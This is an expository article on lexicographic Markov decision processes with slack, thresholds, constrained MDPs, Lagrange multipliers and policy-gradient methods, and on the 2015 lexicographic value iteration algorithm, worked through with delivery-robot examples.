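# Lexicographic Markov decision processes with slack and lexicographic policy-gradient methods

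## Markov decision processes with ranked objectives

A lexicographic Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions with several objectives ranked by priority. The agent does as well as it can on the top objective, then uses any remaining freedom to do well on the next, and so on. The name comes from the way dictionaries order words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

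The model belongs to planning and reinforcement learning, areas of computer science that deal with decisions whose results are partly random. It suits problems where there is no good way to convert one objective into units of another. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, considered a car that can drive itself on some roads and a driver who cares about travel time and the effort of driving by hand. A strict order forbids any loss in a higher objective, however much a lower one would gain, so they also gave the model slack, a stated amount by which a higher objective may fall short of its best to let lower ones improve. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, brought ranked objectives to modern learning algorithms, which must find a good policy by trial and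 error in an environment they do not know in advance.

### A single objective

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states and a set of actions. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the environment moves to state *s′* with probability $T(s,a,s')$ and the agent receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action in each state.

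Later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward *t* steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. With γ = 0.99, in an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. A γ below 1 also keeps the total finite when the process never ends. The discounted total is the return, and the value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state *s* under policy π. The action value is the expected return from taking action *a* once and following π afterwards:

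$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^\pi(s')\big]$$

If the transition probabilities and rewards are known, a planner can find the best policy by value iteration. Value iteration starts with any guess *V* of the state values, computes action values from it, and then replaces each $V(s)$ with $\max_a Q(s,a)$, a step called the Bellman update. Each sweep over the states multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the optimal values when γ is below 1. A policy that takes the action with the highest optimal value in each state is uniformly optimal, meaning that it is optimal from every starting state.

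### Several objectives

A multi-objective MDP has a vector of rewards $(R_1,\dots,R_k)$, with one component per objective. Each policy therefore has a vector of expected returns, and vectors have no inherent ranking.

Suppose a delivery robot has two objectives, a safety score and then parcels delivered, and three possible policies. The "parked" policy keeps the robot in the depot and has returns of (10, 0). The "careful" policy has returns of (9.9, 8), and the "fast" policy has returns of (7, 20). All three are Pareto optimal because none is at least as good as another on both objectives, so choosing among them requires a further rule.

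The lexicographic order is one such rule. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) defines it as ranking a vector *u* above a vector *v* when *u* has the larger entry at the first position where they differ. The parked policy therefore ranks higher because 10 is greater than 9.9, regardless of the parcels.

No real-valued function can represent this order on all possible pairs of returns. Suppose a function *f* assigned a number to every pair (*x*, *y*) with both entries between 0 and 1, and gave higher-ranked pairs larger numbers. Then each *x* would define an interval from $f(x,0)$ to $f(x,1)$, and the intervals for different values of *x* would not overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a rational number that is in none of the others. But there are uncountably many values of *x* and only countably many rational numbers, so *f* cannot exist.

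Shakerinava and colleagues connect this to continuity, one of the axioms of expected utility theory. Continuity requires that for any good, middling and bad outcome, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as the middling one. Someone who refuses any chance of a disaster violates it. Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other axioms but not continuity still amount to maximising expected utility, except that the utilities are vectors compared lexicographically. Shakerinava and colleagues extend his result to sequential decisions, and prove that a finite MDP with a strict lexicographic order and discounting still has a deterministic, uniformly optimal policy, as in the single-objective case. This guarantee is lost when slack is allowed, as the robot example will show.

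### Slack, thresholds and weights

The robot's choice depends heavily on the rule:

| Rule | How the rule works | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Strict order | Only the highest safety score survives | Parked (10, 0) |
| Slack of 0.2 on safety | Scores of 9.8 and above survive; most parcels wins | Careful (9.9, 8) |
| Fixed threshold of 7 on safety | Scores of 7 and above are equally good; most parcels wins | Fast (7, 20) |
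| Weighted sum, equal weights | Totals of 10, 17.9 and 27 | Fast (7, 20) |
| Weighted sum, safety × 10 | Totals of 100, 107 and 90 | Careful (9.9, 8) |
| Weighted sum, safety × 100 | Totals of 1,000, 998 and 720 | Parked (10, 0) |

Formally, the slack problem is a recursion. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, write it for costs, and with rewards it reads as follows. Let $\Pi_0$ be the set of all policies, $s_0$ the starting state and $\delta_i$ the total slack on objective *i*. Then for each objective in turn:

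$$V_i^*=\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{i-1}}V_i^\pi(s_0),\qquad \Pi_i=\{\pi\in\Pi_{i-1}:\;V_i^*-V_i^\pi(s_0)\le\delta_i\}$$

The last objective needs no slack, and any policy that attains its maximum solves the problem. The benchmark $V_i^*$ is the best that objective *i* can reach given the slack on the objectives above it. If the robot had a third objective, and parcels had a slack of 1, the robot could go down to 7 parcels. It could not insist on 19, because the fast policy's 20 went out with the safety filter. (Total slack applies to a whole return. The 2015 planning algorithm, lexicographic value iteration, works with a local slack η, a limit on how far a single action may fall below the best one in its state.)

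The table covers the case where the robot must pick one of the three policies outright. It can do better if it can randomise. If it runs the fast policy with probability 1/29 and the careful policy otherwise, expected safety is exactly 9.8, which the slack permits, and expected parcels rise from 8 to about 8.41. Miura and colleagues point out that, in general, the best policy under slack may have to be stochastic. However, slack limits only average safety, which is still 7 whenever the fast policy runs.

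The robot can get the same expected returns by following a single stochastic policy, which draws its action afresh in each state, as by tossing the coin before it sets out. A policy's occupation measure is the expected number of times, possibly discounted, that the policy takes each action in each state. The two methods can match because expected returns are linear in these numbers, and any weighted average of two policies' occupation measures is itself the occupation measure of some policy.

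A threshold is a fixed level of an objective that counts as good enough. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) contrast arriving at most 20% later than the fastest possible trip (slack) with arriving within 30 minutes (a threshold). The two can select different policies when conditions change. If the robot moves to a rougher site where every safety score drops by 4, the policies are worth (6, 0), (5.9, 8) and (3, 20). A slack of 0.2 still selects the careful policy. No policy now reaches a threshold of 7, so under Tercan and Prabhu's ordering the robot falls back on maximising safety and stays parked. Setting a threshold therefore requires knowing roughly what the environment allows, while setting slack requires only knowing how much loss is acceptable, but doesn't guarantee any particular level.

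Thresholds give a true ranking of return vectors, in which all values of an objective above its threshold count as equal. Slack, which is measured from the optimum, does not give one, because ties between values within a fixed distance of each other are not transitive. With a slack of 0.2, a score of 10 ties with 9.85 and 9.85 ties with 9.7, but 10 does not tie with 9.7. Slack therefore only makes sense relative to an optimum that has already been computed, so the definition has to be recursive.

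A weight sets an exchange rate between objectives. With a weight of *w* on safety and 1 on parcels, the robot picks the fast policy for *w* below about 4.14, the careful policy from there up to 80, and the parked policy above 80. For a fixed, finite list of policies, a large enough weight reproduces the strict order, but how large it must be depends on the list. If the careful policy delivered 15 parcels instead of 8, the weight would have to exceed 150, rather than 80, to keep the robot parked.

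Weights can also leave some policies impossible to select. If a fourth policy is worth (8.5, 10), the careful policy beats it for any *w* above 1.43 and the fast policy beats it for any *w* below 6.67, so no weight selects it. A slack of 1.5 does select it if the robot may not randomise. With randomisation, a mix of the careful and fast policies reaches the same safety score of 8.5 with 13.8 parcels, so the fourth policy is useful only when the policy must be deterministic.

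Papers use the term "lexicographic MDP" (LMDP) for different models. Wray and colleagues use it for the model with slack, Tercan and Prabhu for a model with thresholds, and Shakerinava and colleagues for the strict order. A theorem about one model need not hold for the others.

### Constraints and multipliers

The closest relative of the slack problem is the constrained MDP (CMDP), which maximises one expected return while the others must meet fixed bounds. In the notation of Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*:

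$$\max_\pi V_0(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_i(\pi)\ge c_i,\quad i=1,\dots,m$$

The constraints in a constrained MDP (CMDP) are not ranked, and if no policy can meet a bound, the problem has no solution. That cannot happen with slack, because the policy that attained the previous optimum always remains allowed. The best stationary policy in a CMDP may also depend on the starting state, so there may be no stationary policy that is optimal from every state.

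Once the optimum of a higher objective is known, however, its slack turns into an ordinary bound. For the robot, a slack of 0.2 means maximising parcels subject to a safety score of at least 9.8. The standard way to handle such a bound is to fold it into the objective. The Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V_0(\pi)+\sum_i\lambda_i\,\big(V_i(\pi)-c_i\big)$$

and each $\lambda_i\ge 0$ is a Lagrange multiplier, a price on falling short of the bound. For any fixed λ this is a weighted sum, so an ordinary MDP solver can maximise it. The maximum is never below the true constrained optimum, and the dual problem is to find the λ that makes it as small as possible.

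For the robot, the Lagrangian is 0.2λ for the parked policy, 8 + 0.1λ for the careful one and 20 − 2.8λ for the fast one. The maximum of the three is lowest at λ ≈ 4.14, where it equals 8.41, the same value the robot achieved by randomising. Paternain and colleagues prove that the dual problem and the constrained problem have the same optimal value whenever rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds. If the robot had to choose just one of its three policies, the best it could achieve within the bound would be 8, which is 0.41 less than the dual optimum. The careful and fast policies tie at the optimal λ, so maximising the Lagrangian there could return the fast policy, which breaks the bound. Knowing λ is therefore not enough to find the right mixture.

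Slater's condition holds when some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare. For one constraint, *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) requires a policy whose return exceeds the bound by at least some ξ > 0, and derives from this an upper limit on the optimal multiplier. In the robot example, with a slack of 0.2, the parked policy exceeds the bound by 0.2. Under a strict order the bound is 10, which no policy exceeds, so the condition fails. Every λ from 80 upwards then solves the dual problem, so the optimal multiplier has no upper limit. Skalse and colleagues' algorithm learns the multipliers alongside the policy, and avoids this problem by subtracting a small tolerance τ from the level that each earlier objective must keep.

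### Policy gradients, critics and PPO

When the environment is unknown or has too many states for a table, the policy is usually a neural network with parameters θ. A policy-gradient method runs the policy, estimates from the results how the expected return would change with θ, and moves θ a small step in the direction that increases it. In practice, this raises the probability of actions that did better than the policy's average in that state and lowers the probability of the rest. An action's advantage is its expected return minus that average, $Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$.

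An actor-critic method estimates the advantage using a second learned function, the critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the policy's value function, $V$. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes the critic's role as providing critiques at each step that drive the policy's updates. After a step from *s* to *s′* with reward *r*, the quantity $r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$ estimates the advantage. It is positive if the step went better than the critic predicted and negative if it went worse.

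Large updates can make a policy much worse, because the data come from the old policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) discourages them. One version subtracts from the objective a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the old ones. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) halves the penalty's weight when the policy moves less than two-thirds of a target distance and doubles it when the policy moves more than one and a half times that distance. In the paper's experiments, this penalty did worse than clipping the ratio of new to old action probabilities. Skalse and colleagues present PPO in its penalty form. Colletti and Holzinger show in *KLip-PPO* (2026) that a divergence penalty reproduces the clipped version's gradient exactly if its weight can vary from sample to sample.

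## Strict priority before slack, 1974 to 2004

Dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration, solves a long decision problem by working backwards from the last decision. It usually needs a number for how good each outcome is. Mitten's *Preference Order Dynamic Programming* (1974) replaced the number with a preference relation, which records only which of two options the decision maker prefers. Mitten had in mind problems such as designing a facility or planning a public project over many years, where a simple cost or benefit figure leaves out too much. The method could be run interactively, with a computer listing the alternatives at each stage and a person picking the best one.

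Working backwards is valid only if preferences at different stages fit together. The main condition is monotonicity: someone who prefers one continuation to another must not reverse that preference when the same first step comes before both. The lexicographic order passes this test. Suppose *u* and *v* are the return vectors of two continuations, and *u* is ahead at the first entry where they differ. Adding the same reward vector *r* to both, after multiplying both by the same positive γ, leaves the earlier entries equal and keeps *u* ahead:

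$$u>_{\text{lex}}v\;\Rightarrow\; r+\gamma u>_{\text{lex}}r+\gamma v$$

Averaging over random next states also preserves the lexicographic order, so a planner can run the ordinary backward recursion on vectors and take the lexicographic maximum in each state.

Other rankings can leave the agent with no policy that is best at every point. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2024) gives an example with two moves and a coin toss after each. One action counts in the agent's favour if a particular first-round result is certain to have happened, and against it otherwise. Nothing can guarantee that result at the start, so the best plan is never to take the action. But if the result does happen, the best plan from then on is to take the action, so no policy is best at both points.

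*Analysis of a Preference Order Assembly Line Problem* showed that a procedure for dividing work along an assembly line violated monotonicity, so its solutions might not be optimal. *Analysis of a Preference Order Traveling Salesman Problem* found a similar flaw in a procedure for planning a tour with random travel times, and recommended it only as a heuristic.

Mitten's model had a finite horizon, meaning a fixed last stage to work back from. Sobel extended it to infinite horizons in 1975. He showed that an optimal policy exists if and only if some stationary policy, one that uses the same rule at every step, is optimal. Both theories cover any preference order that meets their conditions, including the lexicographic order.

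### One objective at a time

For the lexicographic order there is an equivalent procedure that never compares vectors. The planner solves the top objective as an ordinary MDP, deletes every action that is not optimal for it, solves the next objective with the actions that remain, and repeats. If $A_1(s)$ is the full set of actions in state *s*, then

$$A_{i+1}(s)=\Big\{a\in A_i(s):\;Q_i(s,a)=\max_{a'\in A_i(s)}Q_i(s,a')\Big\}$$

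This is Wray and colleagues' 2015 filter with the slack set to zero. It works because, with discounting, every policy that uses only the surviving actions is optimal for the objectives already solved. The planner therefore never has to recheck those objectives when it optimizes later ones.

Suppose a delivery robot has three routes and ranks them by safety, then parcels delivered, then remaining battery. Route A is worth (10, 3, 6), route B (10, 8, 4) and route C (9.99, 50, 9). The safety filter removes C and the parcel filter removes A, so the robot takes B, and battery doesn't affect the choice. If a more careful calculation put B's safety at 9.999, the robot would take A and deliver 3 parcels instead of 8. Lower objectives matter only when the higher ones tie exactly, and a tiny change in one value breaks a tie.

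Some problems have many exact ties, although ties are rare when values come from noisy estimates. In *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives*, Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) studied Frozen Lake, a standard test problem in which a robot crosses a slippery grid with holes in it. Their top objective was the probability of reaching the target, and their second was the average number of steps on the runs that reach it. Many strategies tie on the top objective because wandering around an area without holes takes longer but doesn't reduce the chance of reaching the target. On one grid, a strategy that the verification program Storm computed for the top objective alone took 345 steps on average, and breaking ties by number of steps reduced this to 34. Across 100 random grids, Storm's strategy took at least ten times as many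 steps as the tie-breaking strategy on 69% of them, and at least a thousand times as many on 23%.

Mouaddib (2004), in *Multi-objective decision-theoretic path planning*, applied ranked preferences to robot navigation. He modelled route planning as an MDP with vector values and made minimising the use of a limited resource another objective. Wray and colleagues describe this work as using a strict lexicographic order. The paper also covers egalitarian methods, which try to keep the worst-served objective from doing too badly, so strict priority was one of several options. The journal version, Mouaddib (2012), added experiments comparing the approach with single-objective planning. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári had already adapted ordered objectives to reinforcement learning in 1998.

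### When one number is enough

Henig (1994) pointed out that neither Mitten nor Sobel had checked whether a numerical value function underlay the preference orders they assumed. If one did, their special methods would be unnecessary. For example, an ordinary dynamic programme could replace the assembly line procedure on a class of problems where the procedure did give optimal answers.

For strict priority the answer depends on what the number has to do. As with the robot's parked, careful and fast policies, a large enough weight on the top objective gives the lexicographic optimum, provided the MDP is finite, the order is the same in every state and there is no slack. Take two actions worth (10, 0) and (9, 5). With a weight of *w* on the first entry, the lexicographic choice wins when

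$$10w>9w+5,\quad\text{that is, when } w>5$$

If the second action is worth (9.9, 5) instead, the gap in the first entry shrinks from 1 to 0.1, and *w* must exceed 50.

The same reasoning covers a whole MDP with two objectives. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest non-zero amount, *g*, by which any of them falls short of the best top-objective return from any state. Let *D* be the largest difference between two policies' returns on the lower objective from the same state. Any *w* above *D*/*g* works, because a policy that falls short on the top objective loses at least *wg* and can gain at most *D*. With more objectives, each weight has to be large enough to outweigh all the objectives below it in the same way.

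But nobody knows *g* in advance, and discounting can make it tiny. With γ = 0.99, a safety difference of 1 that arises 500 steps from now is discounted to about 0.0066, so the weight would have to be above about 760 to outweigh 5 parcels delivered now. Setting a very large weight as a precaution makes differences in the lower objective hard to detect. At a weight of 1,000, two actions that both score 10 on safety but deliver 0 and 5 parcels have totals of 10,000 and 10,005. A learner whose estimates are off by 0.1% can't reliably tell them apart.

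McGraw-Hill's *Preemptive Goal Programming* (2021), a supplement to an operations research textbook, describes a method that multiplies the penalties for missing top-priority goals by *M*, which stands for a huge number. The method then solves for the goals in stages. The first stage includes only the top-priority goals, so *M* cancels and nobody has to choose its value. Solving a lexicographic MDP one objective at a time has the same advantage.

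Selecting the best policy is also a much weaker requirement than ranking all the policies correctly. A third action, worth (8.9, 20), shows the difference when added to the original pair. At a weight of 20, the totals are 200 for (10, 0), 185 for (9, 5) and 198 for (8.9, 20). This weight selects the best action but puts the other two in the wrong order. If the best action later became unavailable, the agent would choose (8.9, 20), contrary to its priorities. Ranking all three correctly requires a weight above 150.

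If the agent can also randomise, no weight is large enough to reproduce the lexicographic order. A lottery that picks (8.9, 20) with probability 0.91 and (10, 0) otherwise has expected value (8.999, 18.2). The lexicographic order ranks it below (9, 5), but a weighted sum gives the same ranking only if the weight on the first entry exceeds 13,200. As the probability falls toward 10/11, the lottery's first entry approaches 9 and the required weight grows without limit.

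So a single number may do for someone who wants the best policy in one known environment. Someone who wants a reward function that gives the right ranking in any environment, including among policies that are not optimal, needs more. (Weights can fail even at finding the best policy when the priority order changes from state to state.)

### Preferences that force a second reward

Shakerinava and colleagues worked out when a second number is needed. They start with an agent that observes events instead of rewards, and preferences over lotteries whose prizes are sequences of events. The preferences are complete, transitive and satisfy independence, meaning that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which is better. The preferences need not be continuous, so Hausner's theorem gives vector utilities, but it does not fix how many entries the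 vectors have or how the utility of a long sequence breaks down into rewards for single steps.

To get rewards for single steps, they add an axiom called memorylessness. What has already happened must not change how the agent ranks possible futures, except that some events end the process and make all futures equally good. A driver who allows himself one risky overtaking manoeuvre per trip violates the axiom, because his preferences depend on whether he has used it up. If preferences do satisfy it, the utility of an event *e* followed by a sequence τ is

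$$u(e\cdot\tau)=r(e)+\Gamma(e)\,u(\tau)$$

where $r(e)$ is a vector of rewards and the matrix $\Gamma(e)$ replaces the discount factor. For events that don't end the process, Γ has positive entries on its diagonal and zeros above it. A higher-priority utility can therefore affect a lower one, but never the other way round. Earlier models, including that of Skalse and colleagues, usually have a diagonal Γ, which keeps the objectives separate.

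The theorem guarantees a finite number of entries, but this seems to require a further assumption when sequences can have unlimited length. An agent that cares infinitely more about each step than about the next satisfies all these axioms but needs a separate entry for every step.

The Safety First condition leads to exactly two entries. It assumes there is an outcome so disastrous that any lottery with a positive chance of it is worse than every lottery without it. This contradicts continuity, because no gamble between a safe outcome and the disastrous outcome is exactly as good as a less attractive safe outcome.

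Shakerinava and colleagues keep continuity among the safe outcomes and assume that at least two of these differ in value. A safe outcome then has utility (0, *u′*), where *u′* is an ordinary utility, and the disaster has utility (−1, 0). The agent compares the probability of safety first, and compares ordinary utility only when those probabilities are equal. With memorylessness, the utility of a sequence after a safe event that does not end the process becomes

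$$u(e\cdot\tau)=\big(u_1(\tau),\;(1+u_1(\tau))\,r(e)+\gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)\big)$$

The factor $1+u_1(\tau)$ is the probability that the rest of the run is safe. If that probability is 0.9, an immediate reward of 10 adds only 9 to the second entry. A disaster therefore cancels everything the agent earned before it, which a model with separately discounted objectives can't express.

The axiom applies to a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster just as it does to a one-in-ten chance, so an agent that follows it would accept any delay to remove even the smaller risk. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that objectives nobody would trade off may be uncommon in practice. They also say a scalar reward may be enough for a specific task in a known, fixed environment, which fits the large-weight argument.

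### Why one policy can be best from every state

Their proof that a uniformly optimal policy exists uses another form of the one-objective-at-a-time procedure. It deletes every action that falls short of the top objective's optimal value, which leaves a smaller MDP whose policies are exactly the uniformly optimal ones for that objective. Every remaining policy gives the top objective the same value, so any effect of that value on the next objective can be included in the next objective's reward as a known quantity. This gives an ordinary single-objective MDP, and the argument repeats. After the last objective, any remaining action in each state is optimal, so a stationary deterministic policy is enough.

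Constrained MDPs lack this guarantee, which Shakerinava and colleagues trace to a failure of independence. If the robot with parked, careful and fast policies must have an average safety of at least 9.8, the careful policy (9.9, 8) is acceptable and the fast one (7, 20) is not. Mixing each with the parked policy (10, 0), which runs 95% of the time, gives (9.995, 0.4) for the careful mixture and (9.85, 1) for the fast one. Both mixtures are acceptable and the robot prefers the fast one, so mixing the same policy into both options has reversed its preference. Adding slack, which acts as a bound of the same kind, also removes the model's uniform optimality. Continuity matters much less here. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that, over a finite number of steps, a deterministic optimal policy exists for any complete and transitive preferences that satisfy a slightly weaker form of independence,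 even when no reward function can express them.

The proof of uniform optimality assumes that every objective is discounted, but the safety objective under Safety First has a discount factor of 1. Researchers in formal verification, who check mathematical models of systems against precise requirements, routinely rank undiscounted goals. A safety goal is never to enter a bad state, and a reachability goal is to get to a target eventually. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove that for a safety goal, keeping only the best actions still leaves exactly the optimal strategies, so the first step of the argument holds. That step can fail for a reachability goal. If a robot can either walk to the target or wait where it is, waiting looks optimal at every moment because the robot can still walk later, but a robot that always waits never arrives. In Frozen Lake the second objective prevents this problem,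 since a strategy that might loop forever has an infinite expected number of steps once the model is restricted to successful runs. Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives*, handle any finite list of safety and reachability goals, even against an opponent. They delete non-optimal actions after each goal and add a reachability requirement to rule out the loops. The resulting strategies are deterministic but may need memory to track which goals the system has already met or violated.

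## The 2015 model: how much a higher objective may give up

Wray and colleagues relaxed strict priority by giving each objective except the last a total slack δ. Their algorithm, lexicographic value iteration (LVI), converts δ into a local slack η for single actions, which determines the actions that the next objective may choose from. (The full model also lets the priority order change from state to state. This section keeps to one order throughout.)

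### Solving the objectives in order

LVI starts with the top objective and the full set of actions, $A_1(s)=A$. For each objective *i* it then takes three steps:

1. Run value iteration for objective *i*, using only the actions in $A_i(s)$, until the values have almost stopped changing.
2. In every state, keep the actions whose value is within $\eta_i$ of the best:

$$A_{i+1}(s)=\Big\{a\in A_i(s):\;\max_{a'\in A_i(s)}Q_i(s,a')-Q_i(s,a)\le\eta_i\Big\}$$

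3. Pass the sets $A_{i+1}(s)$ to objective *i* + 1.

In each state, the policy takes the remaining action that is best for the last objective. The best remaining action for objective *i* always passes that objective's filter, so every state keeps at least one action.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the first objective has a total slack of 10. LVI sets η = (1 − γ)δ = 1. In one state, the agent has three actions:

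| Action | First objective | Loss against the best | Within η = 1? | Second objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 50 | 0 | Yes | 3 |
| *b* | 49.2 | 0.8 | Yes | 8 |
| *c* | 47 | 3 | No | 20 |

Under a strict order, the agent would choose *a*, but under LVI it chooses *b*, which gives up 0.8 on the first objective and gains 5 on the second. The second-objective values assume that the agent also chooses only surviving actions in later states.

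Action *c* loses only 3, so an agent that met this state once and acted optimally for the first objective everywhere else would stay well within the total slack of 10. LVI removes *c* because it fixes each state's allowance without accounting for how much slack the other states will use. Later work on constrained planning proved that these fixed allowances can leave LVI's policy far from optimal.

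If there were a third objective, the second would also need a slack. With a local slack of 6, both *a* and *b* would remain, since they differ by 5, and the third objective would decide between them. Action *c* would stay excluded however large the second objective's slack was, because each action set is contained in the previous one. Slack on lower objectives therefore never increases the loss allowed in the first objective.

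### Where (1 − γ)δ comes from

Let $V_i$ be the values that LVI finds for objective *i* with the actions in $A_i$, and let $V_i^\pi$ be the values that the final policy π actually achieves. The difference between them has two parts, the loss from the current action and the discounted loss from everything afterwards:

$$V_i(s)-V_i^\pi(s)=\big[V_i(s)-Q_i(s,\pi(s))\big]+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,\pi(s),s')\big[V_i(s')-V_i^\pi(s')\big]$$

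The first bracket is at most $\eta_i$, because π uses only actions that passed the filter. The second bracket is the same kind of shortfall one step later, so it splits in the same way. Repeating this gives a geometric series:

$$V_i(s)-V_i^\pi(s)\;\le\;\eta_i+\gamma\eta_i+\gamma^2\eta_i+\dots=\frac{\eta_i}{1-\gamma}$$

Setting $\eta_i=(1-\gamma)\delta_i$ makes the right-hand side equal to $\delta_i$. In the example, 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10. If LVI had let each action lose the full 10, the total loss could have reached 100.

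The bound covers the worst case, in which the agent gives up the full allowance in every state. This happens only if every state on its path has an action exactly 1 worse than the best and a lower objective favors that action. If the agent gives up 0.8 in every state, the total loss is 8, and if it does so only in the first state, the total is 0.8. Wray and colleagues say users can relax the bound in practice but give no rule for how far.

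The local slack can safely be larger when every run is short. If every run ends within three steps, the series sums to (1 + 0.9 + 0.81)η = 2.71η, so the local slack could be 10/2.71, or about 3.69, which is enough to admit action *c*.

In long tasks, by contrast, the local slack η can be too small. With the total slack δ still at 10, η is 0.1 at γ = 0.99 and 0.01 at γ = 0.999, so LVI enforces an almost strict order. Keeping η at 1 would require a δ of 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

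The benefit of this caution is that LVI's guarantee holds from every state and its policy can be deterministic. A deterministic policy is enough because, once LVI has fixed the action sets, the remaining problem is an ordinary MDP for the last objective.

However, the values that LVI returns for the higher objectives are not the values of its policy. LVI computes $V_1$ before the second objective uses any slack, so it reports 50 for the state in the example. If the policy takes action *b* in that state, the first objective is worth at most 49.2 there, and could be as low as 40.2 if every later state uses its full allowance. To find out how much slack the policy has used, one must evaluate the finished policy separately.

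### Convergence, and actions at the boundary

For a fixed action set, value iteration converges for the same reason as in an ordinary MDP. Take two guesses *V* and *V′* for objective *i*, and suppose they differ by at most *D* in any state. The action values computed from them include the same rewards, so they differ only in the discounted average over next states, by at most γ*D*. The maximum of a list can't change by more than the largest change to any entry, so the updated guesses also differ by at most γ*D*. If $B_i$ is the update for objective *i*, then

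$$\max_s\big|B_iV(s)-B_iV'(s)\big|\;\le\;\gamma\,\max_s\big|V(s)-V'(s)\big|$$

An update with this property is called a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, and repeated updates approach that point from any starting guess. With γ = 0.9, an initial error of 100 falls below 1 after 44 sweeps. The argument still holds when actions are removed, provided both maxima are over the same actions.

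LVI stops iterating on each objective when the largest change in a sweep is at most ε(1 − γ)/γ, which guarantees that the values are within ε of the fixed point. Wray and colleagues then treat the next objective's action sets as fixed in their proof. But LVI builds those sets from the approximate values, so even a small error can wrongly include or exclude an action.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, each action value can be off by up to γε = 0.009, so the measured loss of one action against another can be off by up to 0.018. This doesn't matter in the example, because the losses of 0.8 and 3 are far from the limit of 1. But if there were also an action *d* worth exactly 49 on the first objective and 15 on the second, its true loss would be 1, so LVI should keep and choose it. If LVI measures the loss as 1.001, it removes *d* and takes *b*, and this error of 0.001 lowers the second objective from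 15 to 8.

Mistakes in the other direction do little harm to the first objective. An action that LVI wrongly admits can exceed η by at most 2γε, so the total loss is at most

$$\delta+\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

which here is 10.18 instead of 10. The lower objectives have no such protection, because their values depend on which actions are available, and one wrong inclusion or exclusion can change them by any amount. Proving that the second objective's values converge for a given set therefore doesn't prove that LVI's answer is close to the exact one.

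If no measured loss lies within 2γε of η, this problem has not occurred and LVI's set is correct. Otherwise, the planner can reduce ε and run more sweeps until no measured loss is that close, which will eventually happen unless some action's true loss is exactly η. If the first objective's guarantee matters most, the planner can instead lower the cut-off to η − 2γε, or 0.982 in the example, but this excludes some actions that should be kept.

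Strict priority is the worst case for this check, because when η is zero, every truly tied action has a loss exactly at the limit. In practice, a strict order needs a small positive tolerance, which may let in actions that are not quite tied.

### When the agent cannot observe the state

Wray and Zilberstein's *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, also from 2015, extended the model to agents that cannot observe the state directly. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent uses noisy observations to maintain a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. One of the paper's examples is a car with a sensor that is right 75% of the time about whether the driver is tired. If the believed chance of tiredness is 20% and the sensor then reads "tired", the chance rises to about 43%, ignoring the possibility that the driver has become tired in the meantime.

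A POMDP is equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs, so LVI can apply its filter separately at each belief. Suppose safety is the top objective. Driving by hand has a safety value of 50 if the driver is attentive and 46 if the driver is tired, while automated driving has values of 48 and 47. At a 20% chance of tiredness, the expected values are 49.2 and 47.8, a gap of 1.4, so a local slack of 1 rules out automated driving. If a sensor reading then makes tiredness more likely and the gap falls to about 0.7, the filter keeps automated driving, and the policy may choose it to improve a lower objective.

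Wray and Zilberstein prove that η = (1 − γ)δ also limits the total loss to δ at every belief. They consider slack essential in this setting because two actions almost never have exactly the same value at a belief. Without slack, the top objective would usually determine the whole policy.

There are infinitely many beliefs, however, and exact value iteration quickly becomes too expensive. Their practical algorithm, lexicographic point-based value iteration, updates values only at a finite sample of beliefs. Wray and Zilberstein recognise that the resulting error can let through actions that the filter should have removed, which is the boundary problem again. To compensate, they reduce the local slack:

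$$\eta_i=\max\Big\{0,\;(1-\gamma)\delta_i-\frac{R_i^{\max}-R_i^{\min}}{1-\gamma}\,d_B\Big\}$$

Here $R_i^{\max}$ and $R_i^{\min}$ are the largest and smallest rewards for objective *i*, and $d_B$ is the largest distance from any belief to the nearest sampled belief. The distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they assign to each state. As the sample becomes denser, $d_B$ shrinks and the formula approaches the original one.

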